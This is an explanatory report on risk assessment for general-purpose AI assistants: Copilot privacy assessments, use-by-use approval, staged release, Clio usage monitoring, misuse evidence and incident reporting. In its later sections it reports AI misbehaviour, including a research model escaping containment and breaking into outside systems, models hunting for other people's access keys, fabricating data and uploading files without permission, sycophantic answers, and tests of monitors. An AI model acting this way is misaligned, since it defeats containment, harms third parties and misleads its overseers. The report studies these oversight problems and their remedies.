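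The general assessment was still worth doing because the team found a use outside its three test cases. A user could ask Copilot what mood a named colleague was in, and it would answer from emails and chats. Skipenes and colleagues pointed out that Copilot needed only seconds to search messages that would take a person hours. This was their reply to an argument they had heard repeatedly, that Copilot created no new risk because it only read what the user could already read. They also observed that Copilot tended to agree with leading questions, such as whether a colleague seemed grumpy today.

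SLM Rijk, which negotiates with large software suppliers for the Dutch government, assessed Microsoft 365 Copilot centrally. Its *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) reported four high risks, mostly because Microsoft had not explained enough about how it processes personal data. SLM Rijk also started a fundamental rights assessment to gain experience with the method, but stopped because the method was poorly suited to a general-purpose system. It allowed existing pilots to continue if they were kept manageable, for example by avoiding high-risk uses and uses aimed at processing personal data.

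SURF, the IT cooperative for Dutch education and research, advised its members to withhold permission altogether, as reported in Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025). Amsterdam decided not to start a planned pilot, according to Privacy-Web (2025).

Microsoft then took or promised measures against all four risks. By September 2025 the assessors rated two risks as medium and nine as low (Privacy Company, *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education*, 2025). The medium risks were inaccurate personal data in Copilot's answers and the 18 months for which Microsoft kept some usage data. SURF now accepted limited use, but each institution had to decide which work and learning tasks to allow. Kimmijser, writing on Microsoft's behalf, reported in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (2026) that SURF's advice was unchanged in May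 2026.

The Dutch assessors could settle centrally how long Microsoft keeps data, because that is much the same for every customer, but they had to leave each university to decide whether Copilot should help mark its essays.

### One city, three uses and a fourth

A hypothetical city buys a general assistant and assesses three uses.

| | Minutes of internal meetings | Translating letters to residents | Summarising child-protection files |
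|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Staff who attended | Customer service staff | Social workers |
| Data | The recording | The letter | Reports from schools, doctors and police |
| Serious error | A wrong action point | A wrong date or amount | A missing warning sign |
| Who could notice | Anyone who attended | Rarely the sender, who cannot read the language | Only someone who reads the whole file |
| Conclusion | Approved | Approved for general information only | Refused |

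The city approves the use of AI for minutes on the condition that someone who attended the meeting checks them. The approval excludes meetings about individual employees or residents, where the data and the consequences would be different.

For letters, the city has professional translators check 200 translations, and they find no serious errors. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (at 95% confidence), or 75 of the 5,000 letters the city sends each year. The city can accept that many errors if they lead residents to put their bins out on the wrong day, but not if they cause residents to miss an appeal deadline. It therefore approves the assistant for general information in the languages it tested, and sends formal decisions to a translator.

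In the child-protection files, the assistant might leave out a school's second report of bruises. If the social worker had to read the whole file to check for this, the assistant would save no time. So the city refuses this use, though it could reconsider after a trial on closed cases, where an omission would not endanger a child.

These decisions do not separate the uses inside the software. When a social worker opens the assistant to write minutes, it may be able to search every child-protection file she can open. Datatilsynet warned that Copilot can therefore bring personal data into tasks that do not need any. IBD's *Notitie DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), written for Dutch municipalities, adds that organisations do not always restrict access to their documents properly. The city therefore has to both forbid the use and block the assistant from the child-protection folders.

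A few months later, a housing officer pastes 300 repair complaints into the assistant and asks which are urgent. She sees this as summarising, but none of the city's approvals covers it. The assistant could put a tenant who politely mentions a smell of gas near the bottom of the list. Under the city's rules, she should have asked the city first, as a downstream user would under REACH. The city could then have refused, or allowed a safer version in which the assistant moves some complaints up the list but staff still read all 300 on the day they arrive.

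If she does not ask, the three assessments do not help the tenant. If she had ranked job applicants instead, the city might also have become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25.

### Hundreds of tasks and few assessors

A city with 20 departments and 15 tasks in each would need 300 assessments, which would probably be nearly identical. Data protection law avoids this problem by allowing one assessment to cover a set of similar operations with similar high risks.

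Denmark has tied assessment to specific uses of Copilot in its central government. Økonomistyrelsen's *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), a 245-page assessment by the state's finance and IT agencies, covers three classes of use: internal work such as summarising a report, a support chat for staff about matters such as holiday rules, and help with cases about citizens, including draft decisions. The assessment is not valid for other uses, such as profiling people or letting citizens chat with Copilot directly. It rates the overall risk after mitigation as low to medium. The IT agency serves about 42,000 users, so sharing the assessment could save a great deal of work, although each authority still has to add the details of its own processing.

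The third class is very broad. A draft reply about a permit and a draft decision to stop someone's income both count as help with a citizen's case. A class is safe to approve as a whole only if its uses involve similar data and similar worst errors, and people are equally likely to catch those errors. By that standard, the hypothetical city was right to split its letters into two classes.

Small deployers may struggle to complete even a few assessments. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) calls for a team with eight kinds of members, including security staff, lawyers, data scientists and end users. One person may take on several roles, but a small town may have nobody to fill most of them.

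A shared assessment gives a town technical analysis and bargaining power it would not have alone. For example, in a letter that Belghmidi published for the company, Microsoft promised SLM Rijk a new policy on retaining personal data by 4 April 2025. The town's own part of the assessment can be fairly simple. Vestland fylkeskommune (2025), a Norwegian county, suggests that each unit state what it will use Copilot for and who will update the assessment. If a town cannot assess a use outside the classes of use that the shared assessment covers, it should go without it. The town loses some useful applications, but it has no basis for judging them safe.

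### Uses without permission

NTNU's team assumed that "if it is possible to do, it will be done". With more than 70,000 users, they considered it utopian to rely on measures that begin "you just have to get the users to". Strict rules can also drive staff to use chatbots on their personal accounts. Kimmijser warns of this risk, which is real even though Microsoft has a commercial reason to raise it.

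The best reply is to restrict the system itself. Skipenes and colleagues suggest cutting Copilot off from email and chat, where people write informally, or, more controversially, not giving it to managers responsible for staff. An organisation can also withhold some functions. When Microsoft expanded the simpler Copilot Chat in Outlook, NTNU limited staff to the Teams version from 19 March 2026 until it had assessed the change, according to the university's *Copilot* page. Microsoft has also added a filter meant to stop Copilot from evaluating employees based on workplace messages, which directly addresses the mood question.

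Restrictions have drawbacks and gaps. Privacy Company kept the accuracy risk at medium partly because customers could not adjust such filters, which may wrongly remove information from an answer. In November 2024, Datatilsynet noted that organisations could not switch off Copilot's access to mailboxes. It recommended considering tools built for one purpose, such as transcription. Relins and Birks also prefer single-purpose tools for the police. A transcription program cannot rank complaints, so choosing one would have prevented the city's fourth use even if nobody had foreseen it.

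A deployer that keeps the general assistant could search its logs for new uses, but those logs record what employees do at work. Datatilsynet thought Copilot's log probably fell under Norway's ban on monitoring employees' use of electronic equipment, unless an exception applied. NTNU's guidelines rule out using chat logs to check up on people. Asking staff what they use the assistant for avoids the legal problem, but works only if they can admit to an unapproved use without being punished.

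### Many small uses together

Separate assessments can all be correct and still miss a harm that the uses cause together. Suppose a city approves 20 uses, each of which leaves an uncorrected error in 1% of the case records involved, within the city's limit of 2% per use. If the errors are independent, about 18% of the records involved in all 20 uses will contain at least one error.

Errors can also spread from one use to another. Skipenes and colleagues found that Copilot does not distinguish between drafts and final, checked documents, so a mistake in unchecked meeting minutes could turn up in a letter. They also worried that information would leak between cases. Someone who applies for two jobs at NTNU is legally a party to two separate cases, and the assessment in one must not affect the other.

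Some effects do not come from any single task. If the assistant records most meetings, employees may speak less freely or stay away. Organisations that had introduced recording told the NTNU team that the arguments about it had died down. The team replied that the effect could still be present, because people who objected might have stopped attending or stopped being invited.

Errors from different uses can add up in one case record, so the city needs a limit on errors per record as well as per use, and has to check a sample of complete records against it. It would still need this limit if it approved classes of use or replaced the assistant with 20 narrow tools, which could leave just as many errors in a record. Skipenes and colleagues recommend keeping up-to-date risk assessments of the whole Microsoft platform as well as its parts. A general assessment like NTNU's cannot justify any particular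 use, but it is the natural place to examine the combined effects of all the approved uses.

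## How assessment can continue after release

Neither a city that approves an assistant for some tasks nor the assistant's provider can know what staff will ask of it four months later, but both can keep assessing it. A lifecycle assessment is one that an organisation repeats from development through release and later use. After development, the provider releases the system to a limited group, observes what people do with it and compares this with the forecast. It then revises the mitigations and either withdraws the system or widens the release and repeats the process.

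### What a limited release can reveal

The provider of the hypothetical assistant expected 32 harms a week and got 131.5. Suppose it had started with 1% of the eventual traffic, or 100,000 conversations a week, and the same mix of uses. The assistant would have caused about one harm in the first week against a forecast of 0.3, which is too small a difference to draw a conclusion from. But about 5,000 of the conversations would have been companionship, which the forecast did not mention, and anyone who looked at what people were asking for would have noticed. The provider could then have studied companionship before it let more people in. At 10% of full traffic, there would have been 13 harms a week against a forecast of three, enough to alert the provider as long as someone noticed them all.

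This example is optimistic because it assumes that the first users behave like everyone else. Early users are often enthusiasts, and some habits take months to form. The provider also has to measure the right thing. The small group that tried the flattering GPT-4o update liked it, and OpenAI withdrew it only after releasing it to everyone.

A favourable result also expires. Four kinds of change should trigger a new assessment.

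| Change | Example | What may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| A new capability | The model learns to find security flaws by itself | The list of possible misuses |
| A new tool | The assistant can send email or buy things | The severity of an error |
| A new group of users | A school gives the assistant to its pupils | The estimates of exposure and vulnerability |
| A new pattern of harm | Several users stop taking medicine on its advice | The estimated likelihood of harm |

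According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's risk assessments draw on monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* adds that OpenAI must revise its reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. A new group of users is probably the easiest change to miss, because the product itself stays the same.

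Developers can also reassess a model before release. OpenAI first thought that its model Astra might reach "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in its framework. *Path to Astra* reports that, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that Astra had reached that level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore had to strengthen its safeguards.

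### Staged release since GPT-2

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use for fake news, impersonation and abusive posts. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company published four versions over nine months. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, came out in February and the largest, with 1.5 billion, came last. In between, four universities and institutes studied topics such as bias, extremist misuse and whether software could detect the model's text. OpenAI also watched online forums where people had organised disinformation and abuse.

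It found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse in public forums. Most of them seemed to know little about machine learning, and their interest had declined by May. Solaiman and colleagues took this as a reason to go ahead, but warned that they could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 by model size rather than by number of users. Anyone could download the small versions, so OpenAI could not withdraw them, and their record was only indirect evidence about the large one. Others could also end the delay by reproducing the model. Students at two universities did so independently, and one group published its model, partly to show that this was feasible. Shevlane's dissertation *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, argues that staged release depends on coordination among them. A leak can also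 end the delay. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, but the weights (the model's parameters) leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The same paper notes that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

OpenAI now keeps its strongest models on its own computers, so it can limit who uses them and shut the models down. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described three stages. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

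| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no live internet | Containment and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, internal messages and source code | Training to behave as intended, filters, monitoring |
| Public release | Outside users and their accounts | Training to behave as intended, filters, later investigation of suspicious users |

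Before staff can use a model outside the isolated environment, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around security restrictions and whether monitors can catch it if it does. One test replays past coding work, as in deployment simulation. Before public release, the company runs more tests and reviews the alerts from staff use. Outside parties also test the most capable models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when they needed more time to meet its standards.

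The research stage is included because a model can do damage before release. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model escaped its isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face. On 20 September, an agent in training found a configuration error and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI says a central control can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

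Employees who use the model for hours on real tasks are well placed to find unexpected behaviour, but not unlisted uses. Software engineers at an AI company are unlikely to ask it about a disputed benefit, for example, and none of them are children. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) acknowledges that staged release may not reveal every use, and proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access. This would bring in a wider range of people and protect auditors, who might otherwise fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

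### Observing use without reading conversations

Once a system is public, its provider has a record of how people use it, but that record contains a lot of private information. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic designed to address this problem and find uses that nobody had thought to look for.

Suppose someone writes to Claude every evening about feeling alone since a divorce. Clio first uses a language model to describe each conversation by a few attributes, such as topic and language, leaving out identifying details. One of these conversations might become "talk about loneliness after a relationship ends". Software then converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and groups those that are close together. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short summary. Clio arranges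 thousands of groups under broader headings, and an analyst explores them on a map, which can show how fast each group is growing.

To protect privacy, Clio also discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information.

The hypothetical provider would not have needed a category called companionship, because the method would have grouped those conversations without one. The method is also cheap. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so all 10 million of the assistant's weekly conversations would cost about $4,900 at the same rate. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% under the right heading, compared with 5% for guessing. Real conversations stray from their topic more than artificial ones, so accuracy in practice may be lower. Anthropic has also used Clio to find a network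 of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, a pattern that is not visible in any single conversation.

The published results leave out business customers and everyone who reaches Claude through another company's product. The city's housing officer and her 300 repair complaints would probably not appear in them. Clio also discards small groups on purpose. If the minimum were 50 conversations, Clio would drop a dangerous use that appeared in 40, even though it might matter more to an assessor than all the requests for recipes. The groups also don't show what happened to people after their conversations ended.

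### Moving a misuse risk from suspicion to evidence

Observation is more useful when the provider has decided in advance what it would change. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) arrange evidence about deliberate misuse in three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use.

| Stage | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can X do Y at all? | Experts who try to make it do so |
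| Performance | How well does X do Y? | Standard tests, experiments, comparisons with other tools |
| Observed use | Do people use X for Y? | Monitoring, journalism, incident databases |

A risk should move to the second stage if the model does Y once, or comes close enough that further training or better tools might get it there. The risk becomes more urgent if the model proves cheaper, easier or more reliable than what criminals already have. In 2023, for example, students got chatbots to name four viruses that could cause a pandemic. Policymakers took notice, but the exercise showed only that the risk was plausible, because it did not compare the chatbots with an ordinary search engine. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices belongs to the second stage because its control group had the internet.

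A field experiment that Goldstein and Sastry cite is a good example of performance evidence. Researchers sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the model's letters only a few percent less often than the human-written ones, so a lobbyist could plausibly use a language model to fake public opinion. Evidence of whether lobbyists do so belongs to the third stage.

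At this stage the provider should establish who is misusing the system, for what, and how often. Depending on the answers, the provider may have to return to the first stage with a different form of the risk. Goldstein and Sastry imagine testers who worry that terrorists will ask a model for new chemical weapons, when in practice the terrorists use it to plan the timing and logistics of an attack. The testers would then have to start testing how the model could help with planning. Similarly, in the 1980s American officials feared that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviets break into their networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals who used encryption to hide.

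Evidence of misuse should raise the priority of a risk, but a lack of evidence should lower it only a little. People who misuse a system try to avoid detection, and those who get caught may differ from those who don't. A newer model may also attract people who had no use for the old one.

Goldstein and Sastry accept that their framework works only for misuses somebody has thought of. It would not cover companionship, even after the provider had noticed that use, because nobody involved intends harm. The framework's sequence of questions still seems useful for such cases if the provider asks at the second stage how often the use harms people rather than how well it serves a criminal.

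### Incident reports and the example of medicines

Some harms become visible only outside the system, so providers and regulators also rely on incident reports. In the EU, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Code of Practice gives them 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It also requires them to monitor their models. Article 73 of the AI Act sets similar deadlines for high-risk systems, but it will have little effect until the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027. Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has given large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

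These laws cover grave events. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a voluntary procedure for disclosing lesser ones. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a case. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases take longer. One of the first six cases involved a model that searched public code for other people's access keys and made up earnings data it could not get. In others, models uploaded files to public websites without asking.

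The earliest of the six dated from the previous October. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes them as behaviour the company had observed in the last six months, so at least one seems to have gone unnoticed for a while. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that there is "no industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards". Two months later California sued OpenAI, alleging at least 80 escapes from its test environments. The six disclosed cases and the 80 alleged escapes are different kinds of count, and no court has yet examined the allegation, but the gap is a reason not to treat voluntary disclosures as complete.

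Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for much longer. A trial with 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of missing a reaction that affects one person in 10,000, so they approve drugs knowing that some effects will appear later. Doctors, patients and manufacturers then report suspected reactions. Regulators look for drugs with more reports of a given reaction than expected, and can change the warnings, restrict the drug or withdraw it.

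Doctors may also prescribe a drug off-label, for a condition or group of patients that its approval does not cover. This is the closest medical equivalent to an unlisted use of AI. Eguale and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population*, followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec. Adverse events were 44% more common with off-label use than with approved use, after adjustment for other differences. Where strong scientific evidence supported the off-label use, the rate was about the same as for approved use. The added danger came from the lack of evidence. If the same holds for AI, a council should be more concerned with whether anyone has studied its intended use than with whether the provider listed it.

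Reporting is very incomplete even in medicine. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. At that rate, the 13 weekly harms in the hypothetical provider's 10% release would produce less than one report a week, and the provider would probably conclude that nothing was wrong. There seems to be no comparable estimate for AI, because nobody has an independent count of the harms.

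Reporting may well be worse for AI than for drugs. Prescriptions record who took which drug and when, so regulators have a total to compare the reports with. A doctor also sees the patient again. Someone whose benefits office relied on a faulty summary may never learn that an AI system wrote it, and by the time anyone investigates, the provider may have replaced the model. Goldstein and Sastry recommend letting people report anonymously to a trusted third party. They also note that hospitals and airlines record near misses as well as injuries, which lets these organizations learn from errors that hurt nobody.

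### Where the loop breaks

Monitoring and updating a model after release fails most clearly when its weights are openly released, because the developer can neither watch the copies nor recall them. Journalists and researchers can still find some misuse by following criminal forums and leaked chat logs, but this is slow, and the developer cannot update the copies. A developer can first offer the model as a hosted service and learn from that, as Stability AI intended. But publishing the weights later is irreversible, so the developer must base that decision on an assessment made beforehand, including what others could achieve by training the model further.

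Some harms, such as those from biological weapons, must not happen even once, so a provider cannot wait to observe them and has to act at the first or second stage of the PPOu framework. Near misses help a little. For example, OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" and rebuilt its research systems afterwards. But a company cannot count on a small accident happening before a large one, or on the two having the same cause.

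Privacy limits how closely a provider can examine how people use its AI. In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical conversations. They reported that an attacker who already knew a little about a person could recover that person's medical history in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic's outside auditors had found no way to identify users, but Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider this kind of attacker. They doubt that layers of filters are enough without a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Methods that provide such a guarantee usually make the data less precise, which would hide rare uses first.

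The remaining weakness is that the provider decides what to monitor, what counts as an incident and what to publish. In 2024 Goldstein and Sastry noted that no third party verified whether AI companies would catch particular misuses. This has begun to change. METR and the research organisation Redwood Research published their own investigations of the July break-in. In November 2026 OpenAI began to admit METR and three other groups as embedded assessors, who examine its models and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This is an improvement on a company's word, but OpenAI can still end the pilot, so a legal right of access would be more secure.

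### The public as test population

A moral objection to this whole approach is that the public becomes a provider's test population if the provider learns about harms by releasing a product and watching. Volunteers in a drug trial agree to take part, an ethics committee has reviewed the plan, and they can leave. Users of a new chat assistant may only have clicked through terms of service. Other people bear the risk without using the assistant, such as a tenant whose message about a smell of gas it ranks last. Goldstein and Sastry observe that a provider may fail to respect people's autonomy if the people a model could harm have no part in the decision to release it.

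Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, accepts that societies cannot avoid such experiments, because some effects of a new technology appear only in use. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he adapts the principles of medical ethics into 16 conditions for experimenting responsibly. Several are meant to limit harm. There should be no other reasonable way to get the knowledge, and those in charge should contain the risks, monitor them while respecting privacy, scale up deliberately, and be able and willing to stop. They should also avoid making society dependent on the technology too early. Other conditions concern the people involved, who should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw. A democratically legitimate body should approve it. Vulnerable people should get extra protection or be left out, the benefits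 and dangers should be shared fairly, and any harm should be reversible or at least compensated.

A careful staged release satisfies most of the conditions about harm. The requirement that no other reasonable method exists would have ruled out learning about GPT-4o's flattery from the public, since OpenAI already knew of the risk and could have written a test for it. The requirement would still allow a limited release to discover unlisted uses, because neither scenarios nor old conversations can reliably reveal them.

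Providers do much worse on consent and influence. Companies decide whether to release a model, within legal limits, and a person who closes their account still cannot opt out of a council's use of the same model. Deployers such as the city could fix part of this by telling residents when an assistant has handled their letter or complaint, letting them ask for a person instead, and paying for losses that its errors cause. The city would also learn about more of those errors, because residents who know that an AI system was involved can report what it got wrong.
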